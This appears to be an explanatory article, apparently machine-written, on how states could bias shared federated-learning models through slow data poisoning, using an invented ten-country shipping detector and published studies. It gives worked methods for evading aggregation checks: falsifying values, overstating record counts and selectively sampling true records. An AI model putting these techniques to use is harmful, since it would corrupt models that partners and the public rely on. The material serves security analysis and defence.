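# Slow data poisoning by member states in federated learning

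## Training one model across countries without pooling data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. Each party, or participant, trains a copy of the model locally and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a new shared model. The method suits parties that want a model trained on everyone's records but may not hand those records over because of privacy law, commercial secrecy or national security. However, the coordinator cannot see the data behind a change, and data poisoning exploits this. A participant falsifies its training data so that a model trained correctly on them learns something wrong. In slow data poisoning, the falsification is slight and continues over many rounds of training. A state that did this to a model it shared with other states could shift what the model classifies as normal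 behaviour in its own favour.

The term "federated learning" dates from 2016, when McMahan, Moore and colleagues wanted to train models on the photos and typed text on people's phones without uploading either. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* presented their algorithm, federated averaging, which remains one of the most common methods for federated learning. The basic procedure is the same whether the participants are phones or countries.

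### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them. Federated averaging does this in rounds.

1. The coordinator sends the current weights, *w*, to the participants. With millions of phones it picks a random few for each round; with ten countries it can include all of them.
2. Each participant trains on its own data, starting from *w*. It takes a small batch of examples, measures the model's error on them, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce that error, and moves every weight a small step that way. It repeats this for all its data, often several times over, and ends with its own version of the weights.
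3. Each participant sends its version to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the versions, giving each participant a say in proportion to its amount of data.
5. The average becomes the new shared model, and the next round starts from it.

If participant 1 holds n₁ examples and ends with weights w₁, participant 2 holds n₂ and ends with w₂, and so on up to participant *k*, and if all of them together hold *n* examples, the new shared model is

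w(new) = (n₁/n) · w₁ + (n₂/n) · w₂ + … + (nₖ/n) · wₖ

The coordinator applies the formula to each weight separately. Suppose three participants hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, and their values for one weight are 2.0, 3.0 and 7.0. The new value is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 7.0 = 2.8. The smallest participant holds a tenth of the examples, so a tenth of whatever value it sends goes into the result, even when that value is far from the others.

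A participant can instead send only its update, which is the difference between its version and the *w* it received. Adding the weighted average of the updates to *w* gives the same new model, because the fractions add up to one. A formula that combines many updates into one is called an aggregation rule, and the weighted average is the simplest in common use.

The average of two good neural networks is not guaranteed to be a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained two models on 600 images each from a standard set of handwritten digits. Their average performed badly when the models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did much better on the full set than either model alone. This is why all participants start each round from the same model. Training longer locally also reduces communication. On the same digits, participants needed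 626 rounds to reach 99 per cent accuracy when they exchanged results after every step, but 20 when they took about 300 local steps between exchanges.

The formula works the same way whether or not a participant's data are true. The coordinator does not see the examples and relies on each participant to report how many it has. McMahan and colleagues mention participants that send corrupted updates but leave them outside the scope of their work.

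### Phones, institutions and national computing centres

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes "cross-device" learning on phones from "cross-silo" learning among organisations. In cross-device learning, the coordinator selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 phones for each round from a population of millions or billions. Each phone will probably take part only once, and the coordinator cannot address a particular phone. Cross-silo learning involves a small number of identifiable organisations, which can take part in every round. The survey's examples include hospitals that build a better diagnostic model together and banks that train a shared fraud detector.

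A third setting has grown out of the second, as models have become too large to train without a major computing centre. Exchanging billions of weights over long distances is slow, so each centre trains alone for a long stretch and then sends the accumulated change. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed a version for language models in which eight sites each took 500 training steps between exchanges, so a full run of 64,000 steps needed only 128 exchanges. The resulting model performed slightly better than one trained conventionally on the same amount of data, with machines exchanging results at every step. Increasing the interval from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent.

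DiLoCo's coordinator adds momentum to federated averaging, so that part of the direction of earlier rounds carries over into the current one. If the coordinator drops the momentum and applies the average update in full, the combining step is the same as in federated averaging.

Those experiments used models of at most 400 million weights, but later runs are much larger. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet with volunteers who could join and leave freely. Merges took place every 30 steps, so the interval between them is a design choice and can be short even at that size.

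Government laboratories have also trained models this way. *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports eight rounds of federated averaging across four US Department of Energy supercomputers, with about 40 minutes of local training per round. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories. It began with public research papers and has since trained models on classified machines, using proprietary data spread across the three laboratories. All of these participants answer to one government. A first test across three countries, in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, ended only in September 2026.

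| | Phones | Hospitals or banks | National computing centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | up to about 10 billion | 2 to 100 | 3 or 4 in the American laboratory runs |
| Each takes part in | usually one round | potentially every round | every round, when the coordinator waits for all |
| Coordinator knows who they are | no | yes | yes |
| What one exchange carries | training on one person's data | training on one institution's records | the accumulated change of a long training run |

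Most published poisoning experiments simulate a setting between the first and second columns. A group of states would fall in the third column, or in the second if the model is small. In such a group, a dishonest participant has a fixed and fairly large share of the average and can use it in every round, but the others know exactly who is taking part.

### Honest differences between participants

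Statistics textbooks often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each data point is drawn separately from the same distribution. Data from participants in federated learning almost never meet this assumption. Researchers call the differences between participants' data heterogeneity and describe such data as non-IID.

Avent and colleagues list several ways participants' data can differ, and each has a counterpart at sea. Some participants hold more data than others, as a country with large ports would. The mix of cases can differ, with mostly tankers on one coast and mostly fishing boats on another. The same kind of case can look different in different places, as parked cars have snow on them in winter only in some regions. The same record can also mean different things. Six hours without a signal might be routine where there are few receiving stations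 but odd in a crowded strait. This last difference is the hardest for a shared model to handle because no single answer is right for everyone, and the survey suggests that participants may then need models adapted to their own conditions.

Training takes longer when participants hold different kinds of data. When McMahan and colleagues gave most participants images of only two digits each, training took 229 rounds, compared with 20 in the earlier experiment. This happens because each copy of the model moves toward what suits its own data during local training, so the copies drift apart before the coordinator averages them. Li and colleagues saw this on the supercomputers, where each site held data from a different branch of chemistry. Every local model did worse than the shared one on a test that covered all the branches, and the model from the site with the fewest examples did worst. The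 shared model still improved in every round. In the DiLoCo experiments, sites with dissimilar data learned more slowly at first but ended at about the same quality as sites with similar data.

It is hard to say how well such results describe real countries, because researchers mostly split up a public dataset to get them. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that most of the usual datasets were not designed for federated learning. They add that the handwritten digits have clean, well-separated classes, which can make a method look better than it would on harder data. Most artificial splits vary only the mix of cases, but national records would probably differ in all the ways above at once.

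### Secure aggregation

Even when data stay at home, an update carries traces of the data that produced it. In a simple example from McMahan and colleagues, a model has one weight for each word in the dictionary, and the weights that change in a phone's update can reveal exactly which words its owner typed. Updates from large networks are harder to read, though attacks on them exist. The coordinator can inspect each participant's update unless something prevents it, so *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts a prying coordinator among the threats.

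Secure aggregation prevents it. This is a family of cryptographic methods that give the coordinator the sum of the updates and hide the individual ones. One common method uses masks that cancel. Say three countries want to add the numbers 4, 5 and 3 without revealing them. Each pair agrees in private on a random number, which one of the two adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the first and second agree on 7, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 10, the countries send:

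- first country: 4 + 7 + 2 = 13
- second country: 5 − 7 + 10 = 8
- third country: 3 − 2 − 10 = −9

The coordinator adds 13, 8 and −9 to get the correct total, 12, and divides by three to get the average, 4. It learns nothing else from the three figures, provided the random numbers come from a large enough range. Practical versions do this for every weight in the model and can handle a participant dropping out halfway, which would otherwise leave masks uncancelled. Kotevska and colleagues list secure aggregation as one of several layers of protection for laboratories that train together. However, because it hides individual updates from the coordinator, it also prevents the coordinator from identifying a suspicious one.

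### Anomaly detection and the ten-country example

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what is normal and flags departures from it, which banks use to look for fraud. The usual alternative is to train on past cases marked as good or bad, but bad cases may be rare or not yet found. The detector instead learns from ordinary records, most of them presumably innocent. It computes how far each new case lies from that norm and raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. What counts as normal comes entirely from the training records, with no outside list of right answers to correct it.

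The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example in which ten countries train a shared detector for suspicious shipping. Ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their position, and a crew can switch it off to hide a port call or a transfer of cargo. Signals also fail for innocent reasons, so some gaps are normal. The detector's baseline is the average number of hours per voyage that a ship's signal is off. The honest average across the ten countries is 4.0 hours. The detector flags a voyage when the signal is off for more than 4 hours above the baseline, which puts the alarm line at 8.0 hours. This margin is fixed, so the alarm line rises or falls by the same amount as the baseline.

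Each of the ten countries has a weight of one tenth, whatever the size of its fleet. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic. They also prevent a country from gaining influence by overstating how many voyages it has recorded, which was possible under the original formula. If one country is dishonest, the attacker's share of the average, written α, is 0.1.

A round works as before, but with a single number instead of the long list. The coordinator sends out the current baseline. Each country moves it toward the average in its own records and returns the result, and the coordinator takes the mean of the ten results. One country might honestly record 3 hours and another 5, for the reasons given above, and such differences cancel to the extent that they fall on both sides of 4.0. Suppose the first baseline is 3.0 hours. If every country trains until the number fits its own data, the shared baseline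 reaches 4.0 in one round. If local training covers only half the distance, the baseline approaches 4.0 over several rounds, going to 3.5, then 3.75, then 3.875.

A real detector would have thousands or billions of weights where this one has a single number, and it would use route, speed, cargo and weather as well as silence. None of its weights would be labelled "4.0 hours", so someone would have to feed it test voyages and see which ones it flags to find out what it treats as normal. Averaging is also less straightforward for neural networks, because a network built from the mean of ten sets of weights may not produce the mean of the ten networks' outputs.

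## Which states could do this, and what they would gain

In the ten-country example, the shared detector flags any voyage with more than 8.0 hours of silence. Suppose one country has tankers that regularly go silent for nine hours to transfer sanctioned cargo. Its own port inspectors can ignore the alarms, so it doesn't need to change the detector at home. But the other nine countries use the same detector and would stop the ships. If the shared baseline rose from 4.0 to 5.5 hours, the alarm line would rise to 9.5 hours, and the detector would no longer flag the tankers in any of the ten countries.

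A strategic nation is a participant that wants the shared model to work but also wants it to be wrong in one respect. The country with the tankers still wants to catch smugglers who land goods on its own coast, so most of its data will be true. It also has to limit the distortion, because a baseline of 20 hours would hide its tankers just as well, but the detector would then catch almost nobody and the other countries would look for the reason.

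Even the smaller shift has a drawback for the country. This detector has only one threshold, so it would not flag any ship that stays silent for nine hours, whoever owns it. A larger model that also considers route and cargo could learn to treat long silences as normal on one route only. The country would then get its exemption and lose little. It could also use the same technique to make a rival's ordinary traffic look suspicious.

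A saboteur wants the model to fail and can send any update that damages it. Theorists call a participant that may send anything Byzantine, and they assume one when studying robust aggregation because it is the worst case. In practice, a model that stops working is easy to notice. An outside hacker must break into a participant's computers, possibly without the country that owns them knowing, and loses its influence when somebody finds the break-in. A free rider wants the finished model without contributing, and may send back random or copied numbers instead of training. Those numbers dilute the average without moving it in a chosen direction.

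Careless record-keeping is hard to tell apart from deliberate poisoning. If a country's receiving stations often break down, its records will show long silences that no crew caused, and the shared baseline will rise just as it would if the records were falsified. The update doesn't show whether the errors are deliberate. A government might also know about the broken stations and leave them unrepaired because the errors benefit it.

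### Project Tapestry

States have had few opportunities to do this so far. Project Tapestry comes closest to offering one, since it aims to let institutions in many countries build large language models together. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, announced the project in April 2026.

About 30 researchers and officials met in Paris in May to plan Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* (2026) describes training a shared base model in federated rounds, in which the project reviews each update before combining it with the others and can later roll it back. Each participant may also keep its own version, adapted to its language and laws.

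The first test ended on 1 September 2026. Its four sites were BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and one each in Sydney and Virginia. The project's other members are Stony Brook University and two companies, Flower Labs and Aitomatic. For the next phase, the project added OpenMined, which develops privacy software; Common Crawl, which archives the web; and the GSMA, the trade body for mobile network operators.

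The AI Alliance found that halving the number of merges, with total training held constant, made the result about a third worse. Quality fell much more than in the DiLoCo experiments, though the two tests may have measured it differently. If the finding holds for larger groups, they will want to merge often, which would give a dishonest participant more chances to send false updates.

Hardware also affected how much the sites learned from each other. The Indian site had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, finished processing its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. When sites run at their own speed, a participant's influence therefore depends on timing as well as on the aggregation rule. If a partner dropped out, sites kept training on the latest update they had.

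The next phase, planned for September to November 2026, was to expand the joint training from two sites to many. The next steps on the roadmap are to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to begin use in industry and government in the first half of 2027. A much larger training run could follow from summer 2027 if the project finds enough computing power, data and money.

Tapestry's members are organisations, but some have close ties to governments. India's Department of Science and Technology describes BharatGen as a government-supported initiative in its announcement *Launch of BharatGen*. India's Principal Scientific Adviser has endorsed Tapestry, and the AI Alliance lists Vietnam's National Innovation Center among the bodies engaged in it. The Paris meeting included people from Japan's economy ministry and from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. States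 could come to take part through such ties, but there is no sign that any of them plans to cheat.

So far the project has concentrated on preventing what its chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, calls "capture", in which members lose access to what they helped build because somebody else changes strategy. A strategic nation would instead leave everyone's access intact and change what the model has learned. On the project's technical website, the AI Alliance makes a provisional work group on security and privacy responsible for threat models, secure aggregation and leaks through model updates. The group's description does not mention poisoning.

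### Proposals for shared security models

A proposal from RAND, an American policy research organisation, comes close to the shipping example, although a language model would not inspect ships. *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (July 2026) urges Australia to promote federated learning across the Indo-Pacific. The shared models would deal with cyber incidents, disinformation, financial security and the safety of sea routes. The proposal points to the technical strengths of Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. As evidence that the method works, it cites a Taiwanese financial group whose model had an 80 per cent success rate in detecting fraud.

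All four subjects could give a member something to hide. A government that runs online influence campaigns would benefit if the shared detector treated its style of posting as ordinary, and one that helps its companies avoid sanctions would benefit if the shared model flagged fewer suspicious payments. RAND describes federated learning as cooperation among "trusted partners" and does not discuss poisoning. It also expects Pacific island states to benefit from the model before they have the infrastructure to help train it. Until then, Australia would contribute data about their region, and they would depend on a baseline trained by other states.

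Other plans concern general-purpose models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data. One reason they give is that the values and design choices of whoever builds a foundation model affect every application built on it. This would also give each member a reason to steer the joint model toward its own preferences. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, describes planned work by France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol on federated learning between national computing centres.

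### Research on military coalitions

Military researchers have considered distrust between partners in more detail. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) examines how allied forces could train models together. The US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence funded the work. Allies might exchange models instead of data because, for instance, surveillance records can reveal details of the equipment that collected them. The paper notes that coalition members trust each other to different degrees and need protection against a partner that deliberately supplies poor data.

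Its solution is to score each contribution before accepting it. Quality measures how close the data are to the truth, and value measures how much they change the decisions that result. For partners that exchange data, Verma and colleagues also derive a simple condition. If a partner has *Q* records and a fraction *ν* of them are wrong, it benefits from an exchange when

Q(after) × (1 − ν(after)) > Q(before) × (1 − ν(before))

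The condition is that a country should end up with more correct records than it had. Say it holds 1,000 records, 20 of them wrong, and a partner offers another 1,000, 100 of them wrong. Accepting the offer would raise the number of correct records from 980 to 1,880, so the condition is met. But the condition assumes that errors are random. If all 100 wrong records make the same kind of voyage look normal, the condition is still met, and the model learns to ignore such voyages.

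The quality score has a related weakness. Nobody has a complete and correct record to check the data against, so the proposed system judges new data partly by whether they agree with data it has already accepted as safe. A country whose waters really are different could score badly for that reason alone. When partners exchange only models, the system cannot examine their data at all.

DAIS ITA's *Model Poisoning Attacks and Defences in Federated Learning*, a summary from the same research programme, describes experiments with model poisoning, in which a dishonest participant sends false weights instead of falsifying its data. The attacker made the shared model misclassify chosen inputs without its updates being detected. DAIS ITA places the work at readiness level 3, which on the usual scale means a proof of concept.

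The coalition research and the plans for Tapestry and for RAND's Indo-Pacific models describe no real case of a state poisoning a federated model. States have trained so few models together that this absence is weak evidence of what they would do.

### What a state controls and what it knows

A member state controls its own records, the staff who collect and label them, the computers that train on them, and the record count it reports. A ministry could alter port records before they reach the national computing centre. The centre's engineers would then train correctly on false data, and an inspection of their code and machines would find nothing wrong. Model poisoning gives the state finer control over the update, but it requires people at the centre to take part in the deception.

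If the coordinator weights participants by the number of records they report, a participant can gain influence by overstating its number. In the earlier example, where the participants held 600, 300 and 100 records, the smallest could raise its share of the average from 10 to 40 per cent by claiming to hold 600. Equal weights prevent this, but if the members are organisations rather than countries, a government could gain influence by directing several of them. A government that directed three of twelve members would control a quarter of the average.

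The state also receives the shared model after every round, so it can run its own tankers' voyages through the detector to see whether they still trigger an alarm. If all ten countries take part and the coordinator uses a plain average, the state can also work out the average of the others' figures. Suppose it submitted 5.0 hours and the new baseline is 4.1. The ten figures must add up to 41, so the other nine add up to 36 and average 4.0. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the calculation needs only the published result and the state's own figure. The state does not learn what each of the others sent or how far apart their figures were.

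In the basic threat model, the coordinator is honest and only one participant is dishonest. That participant cannot change the aggregation rule or other countries' updates. Some country has to host the coordinator, though, and that country could do more. In an example from Verma and colleagues, the server that merges the allies' models is in the United States.

A country that joins a group of ten gets a tenth of the average in every round. By comparison, if a coordinator selects 1,000 phones for a round, each has about a thousandth. To hold a tenth round after round in a population of ten million phones, an attacker would need to control about a million of them. However, the country's partners can expel it or retaliate outside the project, so it has good reason to choose distortions that it could explain as honest error.

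### Distorted national reporting in shared statistics

States supplied figures for international statistics long before anyone proposed that they train models together. Distortions in those statistics are well documented, although the motives are often unclear.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the global record of fish catches and generally has to rely on the figures its member countries send, even when they are doubtful. *Systematic Distortions in World Fisheries Catch Trends* (Watson and Pauly, 2001) found that misreporting by countries with large fisheries, combined with large natural swings in some species, such as the Peruvian anchoveta, could create false trends in the world total. The paper compared reported catches with a statistical estimate of what each area should yield. Chinese waters cover about one per cent of the world's water surface, but Down To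 Earth's *Fishy depictions* reports that China accounted for 40 per cent of the gap between reported and corrected catches.

China's inflated figures concealed a decline in the global catch. In Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch*, the ecologist Jane Lubchenco argues that the figures created a false impression of stability. Richard Grainger, head of the FAO's fisheries data unit, spoke of "alleged discrepancies" and thought they mattered mainly for China's own coastal fisheries. The world total is a sum, so a large country's errors affect it in proportion to the catch that country reports. Errors affect an average weighted by data volume in the same way.

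There is little evidence that the Chinese state set out to mislead anyone abroad. In a background report to the study, Pang, Pauly and Watson trace the over-reporting to the incentives of local officials, whose careers depended on meeting production targets. The central government had announced a policy of zero growth to discourage the over-reporting. False reports can therefore badly distort a shared baseline even when the national government does not want them.

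China's reported catches in distant waters appear to be wrong in the opposite direction. SeafoodSource's *China underreporting overseas fishing catch* says that the country reported an average of 368,000 tons a year to the FAO from 2000 to 2011, which fisheries experts consider too low. The possible gain is easier to see here, because low figures make the fleet's effect on West African waters look smaller. But poor record-keeping could produce the same gap, and an estimate of the gap's size can't show its cause.

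The evidence of deliberate changes is stronger at the World Bank, whose *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired a law firm to investigate irregularities, and *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined improper changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. According to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, attempts before the 2018 edition to lift China from 85th place included adding data from Hong Kong. When these failed, staff changed China's indicators for starting a business, legal rights in obtaining credit, and paying taxes.

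Responsibility remains in dispute. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators found the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, had pressed for changes to the method that would raise China's score. They also said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved, but she rejected their findings about her role. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) says Bank insiders acted under pressure from a national government. The World Bank (2021) ended the series the day after the investigators submitted their report.

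This case supports the claim that governments care about their position in a shared index, but the changes took place inside the institution that compiled the results, not in data submitted by a country. The equivalent in federated learning would be a coordinator altering the shared model under pressure from a member, which checks on members' updates would not detect.

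## How false local data becomes a biased shared baseline

A country can bias a shared model by falsifying its own records (data poisoning) or by sending a false update regardless of what its records contain (model poisoning). Researchers do not always distinguish the two terms. For example, the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also counts altered model parameters as data poisoning.

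### What the attacker wants the model to do

Attackers use both methods for several purposes, and these affect the finished model very differently.

| Aim | What the shipping detector would do | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | flag voyages almost at random | falls sharply |
| Error on chosen inputs | pass the voyages of one particular tanker | barely changes |
| Backdoor | pass any ship that broadcasts a secret combination of speed and heading | barely changes |
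| Biased baseline | treat nine hours of silence as normal | falls slightly |

When the shared baseline is biased, the detector passes the tankers even though they sail as they always have, because what it classifies as normal has shifted. Unlike a backdoor, this does not require anyone to put a secret trigger into the input each time, so a search for hidden triggers would find none.

Overall accuracy stays high because it is an average over all cases, and the bias changes the answer in only a few of them. Suppose the ten countries test their detector on 1,000 voyages, of which 950 are innocent and silent for less than 8 hours. The other 50 are suspicious, and ten of those have silences between 8.0 and 8.9 hours. If the alarm line rises from 8.0 to 8.9 hours, the detector misses those ten. Its accuracy drops only from 100 to 99 per cent, although it now misses a fifth of the suspicious voyages.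 Even that drop may not show if the participants supply the test voyages, because the dishonest country's share can contain the same distortion as its training data.

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, put a similar aim into a formula. Their example is a group of banks training a credit model together, one of which wants the model to treat a certain group of borrowers worse. They measure the bias, *F*, among people who deserve a yes, as the difference between the shares of the two groups that get one. Simplified to a single attacker, the problem is to

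maximise α × F, while keeping accuracy ≥ honest accuracy − ε

where α is the attacker's share of the average, *F* and the accuracy are those of the model it submits, and ε is the loss of accuracy it can risk. A strategic nation faces the same trade-off.

An experiment in *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) illustrates how attacks meant to widen bias differ in practice from attacks meant to cause general damage. Without an attack, a model that classified photographs of celebrities was right 91 per cent of the time, with a gap of 0.23 between men and women on the measure just described. Five attacks that other researchers had designed for general damage cut accuracy to between 49 and 55 per cent and left the gap between 0.24 and 0.32. Meerza and Liu's own attack, designed to widen the gap, raised it to 0.45 while accuracy stayed at 83 per cent. That eight-point loss is still noticeable, so whether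 the model seems almost intact depends on how closely the other participants watch its accuracy.

### From altered records to the shared baseline

Suppose a ministry in the tenth country edits its port records so that the average silence per voyage rises from the true 4.0 hours to 7.0. The national computing centre trains on these records, and its copy of the baseline moves to 7.0. The centre sends this result to the coordinator, along with everything true that its model has learned. The other nine countries average 4.0, and the coordinator computes

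0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 7.0 = 4.3

It then sends 4.3 to all ten countries as the new baseline. The alarm line moves from 8.0 to 8.3 hours in every country, including those with accurate records, even though everyone after the ministry did the arithmetic correctly.

The general rule follows from the weighted average:

shift in the baseline = α × (reported value − true value)

Here the lie is 3.0 hours and α is 0.1, so the shift is 0.3 hours. A voyage with 8.5 hours of silence still triggers the alarm.

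The country can shift the shared baseline further if the group instead weights its members by the number of voyages they report. If each country has 1,000 voyages but the tenth claims about 3,860, it gets 30 per cent of the weight. The same lie now produces a baseline of 0.7 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 7.0 = 4.9 hours. The alarm line rises to 8.9 hours, so the detector no longer flags the voyage with 8.5 hours of silence.

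Tankers that go silent for nine hours would still set off the alarm. To hide them in a single round, the country has to raise the baseline to 5.0 hours. With 10 per cent of the weight, it would have to report 14.0 hours, more than three times the honest average, and this would stand out. With 30 per cent, it could report just over 7.3 hours. It could also spread the change over many rounds, as described in the next section.

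The rule assumes that local training moves the model all the way to the average in the country's records. If training covers only half the distance, a country with a false average of 7.0 returns 5.5, and the baseline moves by 0.15 in that round. In a neural network, the rule still holds exactly for each weight if the size of the lie is replaced with the difference between the false and honest updates. The network's output for a given voyage can change by much more or much less than the weights do.

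### Ways to alter the data

Say that half of the tenth country's 1,000 voyages are coastal trips with an average silence of 1.0 hour, and half are ocean crossings with an average of 7.0. The true average is then 4.0. The country has several ways to raise it or to make it count for more:

- **Changing values.** Adding three hours to every voyage gives an average of 7.0.
- **Changing labels.** If the model learns from cases that inspectors have marked as smuggling or innocent, the country can mark smugglers as innocent. An anomaly detector has no such labels, but slipping known smuggling voyages into its ordinary training records has the same effect.
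- **Leaving records out.** If the country drops the coastal trips, the average is again 7.0.
- **Overweighting true records.** If the country enters every ocean crossing five times, the average rises to 6.0. More copies bring it closer to 7.0 but never past it.
- **Overstating the volume.** This leaves the country's average where it was and increases its share of the total.

According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, changed labels are the easiest to notice because they disagree with the rest of the record. For example, a voyage labelled innocent stands out if its record shows that cargo was seized. Falsely adding three hours of silence contradicts nothing else in the record, so it is harder to notice unless somebody else was tracking the ship.

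### Submitting only true records

A country can bias the shared baseline without falsifying any entries by leaving out its coastal trips. An inspector could check each of its 500 ocean crossings against satellite images and find them all correct. But the average it sends is 7.0, the same as if it had invented three hours for every voyage, and the shared baseline moves by the same 0.3.

Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on what the country has promised. If the group's rules call for all voyages or a random sample, the country is falsely claiming that its records represent its shipping. The case is harder if the rules don't cover sampling, because every country selects to some extent. Its receivers cover some waters better than others, and it will probably withhold naval movements. The reasonable test is whether a country departed from the agreed way of sampling in order to move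 the model. The departure can be checked against the rules, but the purpose is a question of motive.

In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe two attacks that use genuine records. In "adversarial sampling", the attacker only chooses which records to contribute, while in "adversarial labeling" it can also flip their labels. They consider both more realistic than inventing records, since somebody inside an institution may be able to ignore some loan applications but not fabricate any.

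Their experiments used ordinary centralised training and models that had to treat two groups equally. Choosing which records to add was enough to make these models less accurate, and the loss was greater than attackers could cause in models without the equality rule. Adding records from the smallest group with its rarest label did the most damage. The equality rule gives a small group as much importance as a large one, so each of its records has more influence. A shipping detector that had to be equally strict with every flag would have the same weakness wherever one country supplied most of the records for a small fleet.

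*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) tested data selection as an attack on federated learning. It simulated 100 participants, at most ten of them dishonest, with a tenth of all participants taking part in each round. The dishonest ones trained on genuine, correctly labelled images, but chose those that were hardest for a separate model to classify. This made the shared model worse at everything else. On a standard set of colour photographs, the accuracy of a small network fell from 59.1 to 39.8 per cent. Flipping labels in the same setting lowered its accuracy by only 1.9 points.

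The experiment showed that true records can do more harm than false ones, but the damage was general, and nobody steered the model toward a particular error. A strategic nation would want to avoid general damage. Selecting true records is also more limited than inventing false ones, because in the one-number detector a country that only selects cannot report an average higher than its longest real silence. A country whose tankers regularly go dark for nine hours already has suitable records.

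### Flipped labels in an image classifier

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied one of the simplest forms of false data. They trained image classifiers with 50 simulated participants, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds. Dishonest participants relabelled all their images of one class as another, for instance every aeroplane as a bird, then trained normally. They did not need to know anything about the model, and they did not alter the training software.

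When a tenth of the participants were dishonest, the default in these experiments, the share of aeroplanes that the shared model recognised fell by 6.3 percentage points. Its results for the eight classes other than aeroplanes and birds changed by 0.3 points in total. Because aeroplanes were one of ten classes, this drop alone would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

The damage did not grow in proportion to the number of dishonest participants. When they relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell as follows:

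| Dishonest participants | Fall in dogs recognised, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

Doubling the dishonest share from 10 to 20 per cent tripled the loss, probably because a classifier picks whichever answer scores highest. A small shift in the scores changes only borderline cases, while a larger one changes the classification of many images at once. At a dishonest share of 40 per cent, the model no longer recognised any dogs, but its overall accuracy had fallen only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent.

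For ten countries, this means that one dishonest country with its correct tenth of the weight might do modest harm, but it could do far more than the simple rule predicts if it inflated its share or had an ally. The experiment's figures will not apply directly to countries, because all its participants held similar data and countries would not. The coordinator also drew five participants at random each round, so the dishonest share varied, whereas a country in a fixed group would keep the same share throughout.

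### An intrusion detector that learned to accept malware

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on an anomaly detector for the network traffic of household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. A gateway in each home trains a model on local traffic and sends the model to a coordinator, which combines the models by federated averaging.

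The attackers controlled some of the devices but none of the gateways. Their devices mixed small amounts of traffic from the Mirai malware into their ordinary traffic. The gateways recorded the mixture as normal and trained on it. The gateways were in the same position as a national computing centre that works honestly with records a ministry has altered.

The attackers had to limit how much malicious traffic they added, because an earlier version of the detector was already running and would exclude traffic that looked abnormal. On average across five types of device, they could add malicious traffic equal to about 37 per cent of the normal traffic before it was detected. In a test with 100 simulated homes, they poisoned the traffic in 20 of them at a rate of 35 per cent. The shared detector then accepted all of the malware as normal. It still accepted all the ordinary traffic, so a test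 on ordinary traffic alone would not have revealed the poisoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a coordinator that sorted the incoming models into two clusters and discarded the smaller one. With 25 poisoned homes, this stopped the attack at a poisoning rate of 30 per cent but not at 20 per cent, where the detector accepted all of the malware after three rounds. The attackers therefore had to pass the stricter of the two checks, but could do so by using less poison.

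The result is closer to a biased baseline than to a backdoor, the paper's term for it. The attackers added no trigger, and the detector let through the malware's usual traffic. The baseline includes that one kind of behaviour as normal and is otherwise unchanged.

The experiment also exposes a weakness in the ten-country arithmetic, where nine honest countries all hold evidence about the same number and pull it back toward 4.0. The honest homes had no Mirai traffic in their training data, so their updates probably did little to oppose the attackers on that point. A large shipping detector could have similar gaps, for example on a route that only one country's ships use. A tenth of the weight might be enough to set the baseline for such a route. The experiment does not settle this, because the attack did not fully succeed when 5 per cent of homes or fewer were poisoned, and the clearest results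 come from 20 per cent and above.

### Worse treatment of one group

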